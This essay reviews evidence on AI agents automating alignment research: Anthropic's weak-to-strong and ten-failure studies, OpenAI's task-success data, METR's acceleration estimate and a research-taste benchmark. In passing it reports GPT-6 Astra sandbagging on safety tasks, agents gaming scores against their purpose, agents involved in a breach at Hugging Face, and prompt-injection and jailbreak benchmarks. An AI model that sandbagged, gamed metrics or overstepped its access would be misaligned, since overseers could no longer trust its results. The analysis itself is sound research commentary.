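One response is to make more of alignment research checkable. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) proposes a large benchmark of safety research tasks with numerical scores, such as finding a model's hidden objective or making it resist attempts to get around its safety training. Small benchmarks already exist for particular skills. A large one could show researchers which tasks they can hand to which models, and might catch models that underperform on purpose, as OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra doing on safety research tasks. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to choose the metrics, and that some questions are hard to turn into a number, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

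Researchers disagree about how much of the necessary work such a benchmark could cover. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that safety research is not drastically different from other research. Carlsmith reports that some people consider conceptual research almost the only kind that matters, while others consider it basically irrelevant. Africa thinks most agendas stall at formalization, which seems to conflict with Leike's remark that his team spends very little time on decisions of taste. Both could be right, since a step that takes 5% of the hours can still hold up everything after it. Their teams also do different work, and a team that mostly runs experiments may have chosen questions that were already easy to state.

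Carlsmith gives the most detailed case for optimism. The full path to a safe superintelligence will need conceptual research, Carlsmith expects, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy, human-level AI researcher mainly with experiments like those they already run. That AI could then help with the conceptual work. Experiments could also help people get better at judging such work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the AI to reach those results. Carlsmith admits that such tests are harder to run in fields like philosophy, which often lack agreed answers to compare with.

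Even on this plan, someone has to decide whether the AI researcher is safe enough to rely on, and Carlsmith agrees that this takes at least some conceptual work. Carlsmith thinks there may be so little of it that people can do it without much help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people will get the conceptual work wrong, even if AI has done the checkable research well.

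## What have AI agents achieved on alignment problems that people set?

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme come close to testing the strict version of an AI that solves problems but cannot choose them. In both, people chose an alignment problem and decided how to score solutions, then left AI agents to find methods that scored well.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems whose work they cannot judge reliably. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem, with a weak AI model in place of the people. The weak model labels examples, some wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers try to make the stronger model as good at the task as it would have been with correct labels.

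In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot replies is better. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion.

The score compares three models, which the research group EleutherAI describes in an account of earlier work by Burns and colleagues. One is the weak teacher, another is the student trained on the teacher's labels, and the third is a copy of the strong model trained on correct labels, which serves as the ceiling. The "performance gap recovered" (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

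PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

For example, if the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, such as training the student only on labels the teacher was confident about. Their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23. The team then started nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, standard training tools and the code for the earlier methods. The agents could read each other's findings and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Within five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method reached 0.97. The computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

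The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 overstates how much better the agents are at research. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time, and they tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively let the agents tune on the test data, so the best score is probably somewhat too high.

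Even so, 800 hours of human research would cost far more than $18,000. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study, it would cost $120,000.

### One of the agents' methods, step by step

Several of the agents' methods combine the teacher's labels with what the strong model already knows. One of these, EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. It has five steps:

1. Before any training, ask the strong model which reply in each pair is better. Repeat the question with different wordings and with the replies in both orders, and record how strongly the model leans each time.
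2. For each pair, note how confident the teacher was, how far the strong model leaned on average, how much its leaning varied, and whether the two models agreed.
3. Estimate how often the teacher makes mistakes on pairs of each kind. There are no correct labels to compare with, so choose the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the strong model's leaning to get the probability that the first reply is better.
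5. Train the strong model on these probabilities. Then use its new judgments to re-estimate the teacher's error rates and recalculate the probabilities. Do this twice.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. On pairs like this one, the teacher picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The probability that A is better is then

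(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.57

The new label therefore slightly favours A, contradicting the teacher's label. If the strong model had started at 50%, the same calculation would give 0.36, and the new label would favour the same answer as the teacher's. The method can correct the teacher's mistakes only where the strong model's own prediction is fairly confident.

Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas intuitive, and understood and checked them in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them, so the checking time c in the speed-up calculation was small. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then produce methods that people can't follow.

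### Other tasks and a production model

A method that works for one pair of models and one dataset may depend on their quirks. To test this, the team applied two of the agents' best chat methods to two new tasks, checking answers to mathematics problems and computer code. The team could adjust numerical settings but not the methods themselves.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best chat method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers before training, and these were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

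The team also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The strong model's leanings on Anthropic's data were too weak to correct many labels, much like the case above where the model starts from 50%.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's summary both say this was the most effective method, but the full report identifies it as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 might have done better or worse. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for its opinion too crudely, since it had to answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

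One unsuccessful attempt is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail at scale, but it is a good reason not to treat a high PGR on small models as progress on production models. The agents succeeded at the task they were scored on, which was helping one small model learn from another, but they weren't asked to find a method that would work on Claude.

### Ten alignment failures

The August 2026 report by Chen and colleagues is now titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The original title included the word "reliably" and did not limit the claim to well-characterized failures. The report covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, unsupported claims and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is processing. For each failure, the team picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had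 plenty of room to improve.

Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five others, based on Claude Opus 4.8, then proposed and tested methods for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Before training, the agent had to describe the method in a short paper, and a separate AI monitor checked the code. The rules barred agents from writing the model's training answers or taking them from any larger model, so they could not simply teach the model to imitate Claude.

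Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

On one test of unsupported claims, the untrained model scored 0.577. A method that raised this to 0.8 would close 0.223/0.423, or 53%, of the gap between the untrained model's score and 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark (the nth root of the product of n shares), so an agent cannot do well by excelling on one benchmark and ignoring the others. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, its geometric mean is 40%, while the ordinary average would be 57%. If there is even one benchmark it fails to improve, its overall score is zero.

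According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. On sycophancy, the best run reached 26.4%, a geometric mean across three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report that its winning method closed 68% of the gap on feedback about users' work and 33% on protecting people's self-image. These figures imply that it closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third benchmark, which tests whether a model changes its answer to suit a user's stated belief. The study defines sycophancy as this behaviour, so the method helped least with the failure people had described.

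All ten winning methods also made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The team rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but the tests were small, so a fall of up to roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. Chen and colleagues accept that their check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities stayed the same.

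### Did the improvements carry over?

The team kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. For deception, the agents worked on parts of MASK, and the hidden test was DeceptionBench, which gives models other reasons to lie. The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. This generalization is fairly narrow, because the team deliberately chose hidden tests that involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents worked on. The deception tests, for example, cover only lying under pressure, and a model that lies because someone told it to may need a different fix.

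The winning methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These tests used other open models, while the attempt with Claude Sonnet 4 used a company's own training process.

Another test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents a scenario and talks to the model, and an AI judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The winning methods improved the rating for almost every failure, but often by less than the benchmarks suggested. On deception, the winning method closed 82% of the benchmark gap, but its Petri rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to a perfect 1. A method from the middle of the ranking did just as well, with 5.4.

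On prompt injection, the rating fell much further, from 8.7 to 2.1, but a mid-ranked method had already reached 2.5. The later part of the search therefore raised benchmark scores but did little to improve behaviour in new situations. Chen and colleagues examined only four methods for each of these two failures, and leave open whether the gains level off.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested over 50 sets of training data. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent worked on a production-grade model from the start, it did not have to transfer a method from a small one. But Petri was both the target and the final test, and it covered only ten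 failures, so the released model may be much better aligned in ways that nobody measured.

### The agents and 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method, under the same rules as the agents. The team then implemented and scored each idea.

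The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching at a cost of roughly $4 an hour per agent in model use. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a result and the researchers could not. This was a severe handicap for the researchers, since even a good idea scores zero if the version tested slightly worsens one benchmark.

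The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only by random measurement error, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations of that error above the method's true value. The hidden benchmark and Petri are a partial check on this, because a lucky score on one test should not repeat on another. Finally, researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, or more time and reason to develop them.

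On deception, the six human ideas closed an average of 20% of the gap, but the best one came fairly close to the agents' best method, which Anthropic puts 20% ahead. The two methods were also very similar, since both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly. The researcher concentrated the training on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agents added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without contradicting everything.

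So the researcher had found the right basic idea without seeing how it scored. In this case at least, the agents' main advantage seems to have been that they could refine the idea many times. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work accordingly: people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people develop those methods further.

### Why starting directions helped only once

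The two studies seem to disagree about whether agents need direction from people. Wen and colleagues ran one team of nine agents with no starting directions and another in which each agent had a different one. The directions were deliberately vague, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight than others. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The team without them soon settled on a few approaches, especially ones in which a model learns from its own predictions, and scored a little under three times the human baseline of 0.23.

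Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. All five agents in a guided run received the same idea, so the comparison tests whether an expert's idea is a better place to start, but not whether agents benefit from starting in different places.

A smaller experiment on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, did test variety. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea for all their agents to share, and seven received five ideas, one for each agent. The three groups did about equally well, with the unguided teams slightly ahead at the end. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety on a scale from 0 bits, if all recent methods belonged to one family, to 3 bits, if all eight families were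 equally common. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but this gap disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half, all the teams were near 0.4 bits.

The results are compatible if different starting points help only when the agents keep pursuing different approaches for long enough. In the weak-to-strong study, the directions kept their approaches different, while in the jailbreak experiment the agents soon converged anyway. The jailbreak agents had instructions to try the researcher's idea first, but they could abandon it if something else clearly worked better.

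Converging may also have done less harm in the later study. Its agents all began by surveying published methods, and good methods for these failures already existed. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published approach. Agents lose little by converging on a good approach, but for weak-to-strong supervision, no published method came close to the best one the agents found.

Luck may explain part of the difference too. Wen and colleagues compared just one team that had directions with one that didn't. When Chen and colleagues repeated runs of their set-up, the results varied by more than they had changed when parts such as the shared forum were removed. The studies also used different problems and different versions of Claude, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

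### What this says about taste within a fixed problem

The weak-to-strong study suggests that agents can be poor at dividing their effort among approaches, and that people can correct this without much research taste of their own. Nobody had to know which direction would work best, and the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

Claude was no better at judging in advance which ideas would work. When the team had it write many specific ideas before the search began, the agents did much worse than when they were given vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded principled but did not work, and most were similar to each other.

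The agents were better at learning from experiments. Those without a prescribed workflow tended to test an uncertain assumption using little compute before starting a full training run. An agent could also read the records of a failed run, find that a setting had made the training unstable, and fix it, whereas a simpler search program would have dropped the idea. These observations come from informal trials during development, but they suggest that the agents had a fair amount of experimental taste.

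The later study suggests that an expert's choice of method adds little if agents can try 150 methods and score each one. Human ideas may still have helped, since the agents that chose their own direction had read the same human research as the others. Chen and colleagues also found that the agents' usual choices were not always the best available. They ran two extra searches that accepted only methods an AI judge found surprising. In Petri tests, the winning method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

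Wen and colleagues question whether research needs taste or just diversity, and Anthropic suggests that having many ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Both rely on judging ideas afterwards, which was unusually easy here because the agents could see from a score at once which method had worked best. Their conclusion is reasonable for choosing methods. But the studies did not test how well the agents could judge whether weak-to-strong supervision is a good model of people supervising a superintelligence, or which of the ten failures matters most. No benchmark score would have settled either question.

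### What people supplied

In both studies, people did a lot of work before the agents started.

| | Weak-to-strong study | Study of ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How can a strong model learn from a weak teacher? | How can training reduce this specific failure? |
| Data | Chat, mathematics and code tasks, and the teacher and student models | Benchmarks that people had checked by hand, and a small model with each failure |
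| Score | PGR | Geometric mean of the gaps closed |
| Safeguards | Hidden test labels, and new tasks for the final check | Hidden benchmarks, code review, limits on lost abilities, and a search for cheating afterwards |

These choices strongly affected what the agents produced. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week making a 32-billion-parameter model safer in ten ways at once. The team rejected any version that refused harmless requests clearly more often than the original model did. The best version to pass scored 21.6 out of 100, while a rejected one scored 48.0. Without that rule, the search would have returned the higher-scoring version, which looked safer partly because it refused more often.

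The choice of benchmarks mattered just as much. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and hardly any of the improvement carried over to the other benchmarks.

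The safeguards did not remove every problem, and in both studies agents sometimes raised the score in ways that defeated its purpose.

### From finding methods to designing evaluations

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. People need to find measures that agents can improve without just exploiting the quirks of a dataset. The single-benchmark experiments support this conclusion well. Agents were equally free to choose methods with one benchmark or several, but their results carried over reliably only when they had several. Chen and colleagues add that it is hard to predict which benchmark will lead to a fix that generalizes.

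The studies do not show how much agents would speed up alignment research as a whole. The $18,000 covers computing and model use but not building the tasks, which Wen and colleagues say took substantial effort. If each new problem needs similar preparation, that work limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. The preparation matters less if many teams can reuse the same evaluation. For example, other researchers had already built most of the benchmarks used in the study of ten failures.

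Some failures are too new to have a benchmark, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, so agents have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. An agent could not test 150 fixes for such a failure in 48 hours, so it would lose part of its advantage over people even with a good evaluation.

Wen and colleagues hope weak-to-strong supervision itself could eventually ease the bottleneck. If a method worked across many fields, people could use it to train AI on tasks they can judge only imperfectly. Anthropic's example is planning research projects, which is close to posing problems. But the best method so far recovered less than half the gap on code, and people could measure this only because they had the correct answers. Research plans have no answer key, so it would be much harder to tell whether the method had worked.

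## How much do AI assistants speed up research inside AI companies?

In Anthropic's two experiments, people prepared a scored problem before any agent started. Researchers at AI companies rarely do this for everyday work, and instead hand an agent whatever needs doing, such as a bug to fix or a training run to watch. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system is close to the strict version of the solver without taste, so the records of companies that use such agents are some evidence of how useful the solver would be.

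### How many tasks the agents finish

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI estimated that, of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% without human help in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

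Success varied even more with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both kinds of task are fairly well defined, so a clear goal is not enough for today's agents to succeed.

According to OpenAI's September report, the hours are estimates of how long a person would have needed, and an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI did not time people doing the same tasks. It also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may overstate the agents' performance, because it is often hardest to tell whether a task succeeded when the task required judgment. The November comparison uses an updated method.

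OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. Suppose the agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks involving serving code. If researchers assign equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52%. If they learn what the agents are good at and make monitoring 80% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 68%, although the agents have not improved. If they instead assign harder tasks, the rate can fall even as the agents get better.

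Researchers are using agents much more. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports a similar trend. But these figures measure an input to research, not its output, and part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models.

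### From finished tasks to faster research

An agent that completes 46% of tasks might make research only 26% faster. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes explaining a three-hour task and checking the result, and does the whole task personally whenever the agent fails. The task then takes the researcher an average of 1.95 hours (0.33 + 0.54 × 3), so solving goes about 1.5 times as fast. If solving takes 60% of research time, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.26 times. At March's success rate of 23%, the overall speed-up would have been 1.08 times.

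The same 46% success rate could also produce a larger gain if researchers help the failing agents. If they give each one half an hour of guidance and half of the failed tasks are then completed, the average time falls to 1.4 hours and the speed-up rises to about 1.5. The speed-up therefore depends on much that the success rate without help doesn't measure, including how long it takes to notice a failure. That rate also counts tasks that nobody would have done without an agent.

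Some of the gain comes from researchers getting help from an agent when a problem comes up, instead of waiting for a colleague. OpenAI's research teams have held office hours where colleagues could get help with experiments that would not run. Several teams have seen attendance fall in 2026, and one has stopped holding the sessions. A researcher who doesn't have to wait for the next session may get an experiment running days sooner, even when the fix takes only an hour.

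Code and experiment counts give conflicting impressions of the speedup. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that in OpenAI's November charts, lines of code changed per contributor have grown about eightfold, while experiments per researcher have nearly levelled off. Researchers may lack the computing power to run more experiments, they may be running out of experiments that seem worth doing, or the extra code may serve other purposes. The charts can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, but a shortage of computing power would make taste more valuable, since researchers would have to choose which experiments to leave out.

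A comment on Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output describes something similar in product development. The commenter's team can now test more ideas, but about the same share of them turn out to be good. If that share holds, testing more ideas still produces more good ones, as long as people keep having ideas to test.

### What people still decide

According to OpenAI's September report, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In November the company still described humans as "central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

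OpenAI's usage data fit this description. The company sorted everything its agents wrote by Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the results. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026, notably in technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total.

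That fraction probably understates how much agents influence decisions, because an agent can suggest dropping an experiment in one sentence but may write thousands of lines of code for it. To measure that influence, OpenAI would have to record how often researchers followed such suggestions and whether they would have made the same choice anyway.

Academic scientists already ask AI what to study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring possible directions, the scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a particular research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. So AI already plays some part in choosing research, at least by suggesting options. The messages do not show how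 good its proposals were, and these scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they may be keener on AI than most scientists.

It can also be hard to tell afterwards who had the idea. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published document on the model's abilities and risks, staff credited the model with several large research achievements in the first weeks of use, but these claims did not hold up. In some of the apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that people had specified.

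Researchers can easily credit an AI with their own ideas. A researcher might suggest in passing that a training problem comes from the order of the data, then come back the next day to find that the agent has tested twelve orderings and fixed the problem. The agent did nearly all the visible work, but the researcher supplied the guess that made it worth doing. If many apparent discoveries are like this, people will overestimate AI's research taste and underestimate their own contribution. Researchers may also make the reverse mistake and forget that an idea first came up in a conversation with the AI.

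### Asking the staff

Anthropic also asked 18 staff members how Claude Mythos Preview compared with a colleague. According to the results quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. It concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also placed a later model, Claude Mythos 5, well below its human engineers at automated AI research.

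Those results are weak evidence about speed, because an assistant can save people a lot of time without being able to replace any of them. Anthropic separately asked 16 staff members how much the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 increased their productivity. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%, or about 2.5 times the output.

It is unclear what such an average means for a company. Suppose AI makes one researcher 1.3 times as productive and another 8 times, the two ends of that range. If they work independently for the same hours, together they produce 4.65 times as much as before. But if every project needs work from one and then the other, and their parts used to take equal time, projects go only 2.2 times as fast, because the part done by the researcher with the smaller speedup now takes up most of the schedule. Redwood Research complains of a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's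 claim of a fourfold gain from Mythos.

The answers may also be wrong. A comment in *wunan's shortform* cites METR's early-2025 trial as a reason to doubt reports of large gains. In that trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and were allowed to use AI on a random subset of the tasks. The tasks took them 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, although agents have improved too much since then for it to show how useful they are now. People probably notice the typing they avoided more than the short periods they spent waiting, rereading and correcting.

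METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the wording of the questions could have affected the answers. Redwood Research is less dismissive and considers surveys of employees, managers and leaders one of the best current ways to estimate the speed-up, especially from models that nobody outside the company can use.

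OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's other resources they would give up to keep the best coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of the staff or 30% of the computing. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. OpenAI's question is probably better than "how much faster are you?" because it makes people compare agents with something else they value, though it is still hypothetical. A team with 1.7 times the labour would speed up by less than that if its computing stayed the same.

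### Measuring the pace of progress

A company can avoid some of these problems by measuring how fast its models improve. If agents speed up research, better models should arrive sooner, whatever the staff believe. The measure includes time lost to checking, bad ideas and waiting for computers.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

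The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. On Anthropic's version of the index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

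METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the 80% guess is right, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). METR's lower and upper figures for the total speedup, 1.3 and 3, would give AI speedups of about 1.2 and 2.1.

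Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2x and added that the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version.

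Grendel1209 thinks OpenAI's data should make people doubt METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a doubling caused by AI at one company should be visible at the other, yet experiments per researcher at OpenAI have hardly grown. This challenge is fair but weak, because the number of experiments could stay level while researchers used agents to design better ones, and the two companies may have different bottlenecks.

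If METR is roughly right, AI can speed up AI development considerably even when people still make the main research decisions. The figure of 1.7 is well below the eightfold increase in code, which would make sense if other parts of the work have become the bottleneck. However, Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

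### Does alignment research gain as much?

Neither company has published a comparable estimate for alignment research. OpenAI measures its researchers' contributions to each area in weeks of work, and contributions to safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any area. But OpenAI links the increase to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents were involved in a breach at the AI company Hugging Face. The increase therefore reflects more people working on safety and does not show that each of them got more done.

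METR's figure may not apply to alignment research either. Lorica points out that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and alignment has fewer of those. An index of scores on tests such as MASK could rise twice as fast as before even if researchers were no closer to knowing when to trust a model.

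## How well do current models judge and choose research problems?

A METR risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies found no sign that any company let its agents decide what to research or how to spend money (cited in Kanke 2026, *rTaste*). This is weak evidence about what the models could do, because the companies may just be cautious.

Several research teams tested models on problem selection in 2026. Nobody has an answer key that lists the true value of research problems, so each team used a substitute, such as experts' preferences, the papers a field later published, or the results of small experiments.

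### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues built the test closest to alignment. They started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and AISI had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each proposal to a question that might have motivated it. One question was what research would help if defences against prompt injection do well on benchmarks but new attacks still get through in real use. The team threw out questions that were too vague or gave away the original idea, and added some of its own. The model then wrote 80 short proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automatic filtering reduced these to three per question. This left 45 questions and 135 AI-written proposals.

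Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical AI idea, a 3 meant something a trainee researcher might suggest over lunch, and a 5 meant the work of an experienced full-time researcher. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals, first alone and then again after discussing them with a partner, and reported how confident they were. They had about six minutes to read and score each proposal, and another four to discuss it.

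When two researchers both had a preference between two proposals, their first judgments matched 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and afterwards researchers agreed with those from the other pair 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after a discussion, and these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

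Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23% of them, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In another 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. More reading time would prevent the misreadings, and experiments might settle some of the factual disputes, but experiments can't determine how much weight to give novelty.

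These figures allow a rough estimate of r, the correlation between people's estimates and the true values of problems. If scores follow a bell curve and two researchers' scores have a correlation of ρ, they agree about a random pair of proposals this often:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Agreement of 53% implies that ρ, the correlation between two researchers' scores, is about 0.09. If the researchers are equally good judges, and their scores are correlated only because both reflect true quality, then ρ = r², where r is the correlation between a researcher's scores and true quality. That makes r about 0.3. Someone with that r who picks the problem they score highest out of 20 can expect one about 0.6 standard deviations better than average, compared with 1.5 for someone with an r of 0.8.

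This estimate is very uncertain, and any r from 0 to about 0.5 would fit the data. It may also be too low for real decisions. The three proposals in each set answered the same question and had passed the same filters, so they probably differed less in quality than the problems a team usually chooses from.

### From noisy scores to an answer key

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. They could pair proposals written for different questions because the researchers had used the same scale for all of them. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

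To estimate expert accuracy on these pairs, the team compared each answer with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with whoever set that answer. The proposal these researchers scored higher matched the answer 77% of the time.

The 77% is a fairly rough benchmark. When the team randomly varied which pairs it dropped to enforce the limit of ten, the figure ranged from 70% to 82%. One researcher supplied about 40% of the answers, so a model has to match that person's taste to do well. The figure also describes people who had talked to a colleague, which the models could not do. Before the discussions, even researchers who felt strongly and saw a two-point gap agreed with others only 46% to 59% of the time.

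The benchmark also contains few outstanding proposals. Researchers gave a 5 in only 20 of 1,071 scores, and only two of the 50 proposals got a 5 from the researcher who set the answer. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model can tell a weak idea from a decent one. A model could be better or worse at recognising excellent ideas, which matters more when a team can pursue only a few.

### How the models did

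Baig and colleagues asked 19 models to estimate how likely each proposal was to be the researcher's choice. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. The lowest score was 41%. Only Fable 5 scored higher than guessing could plausibly explain, and only by a narrow margin.

Even Fable 5's result could be luck. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.2 percentage points. The best of 19 independent guessers would on average score just under 60%, which is 1.84 standard deviations above 50%. Fable 5 got only about one more pair right than Kimi K3.

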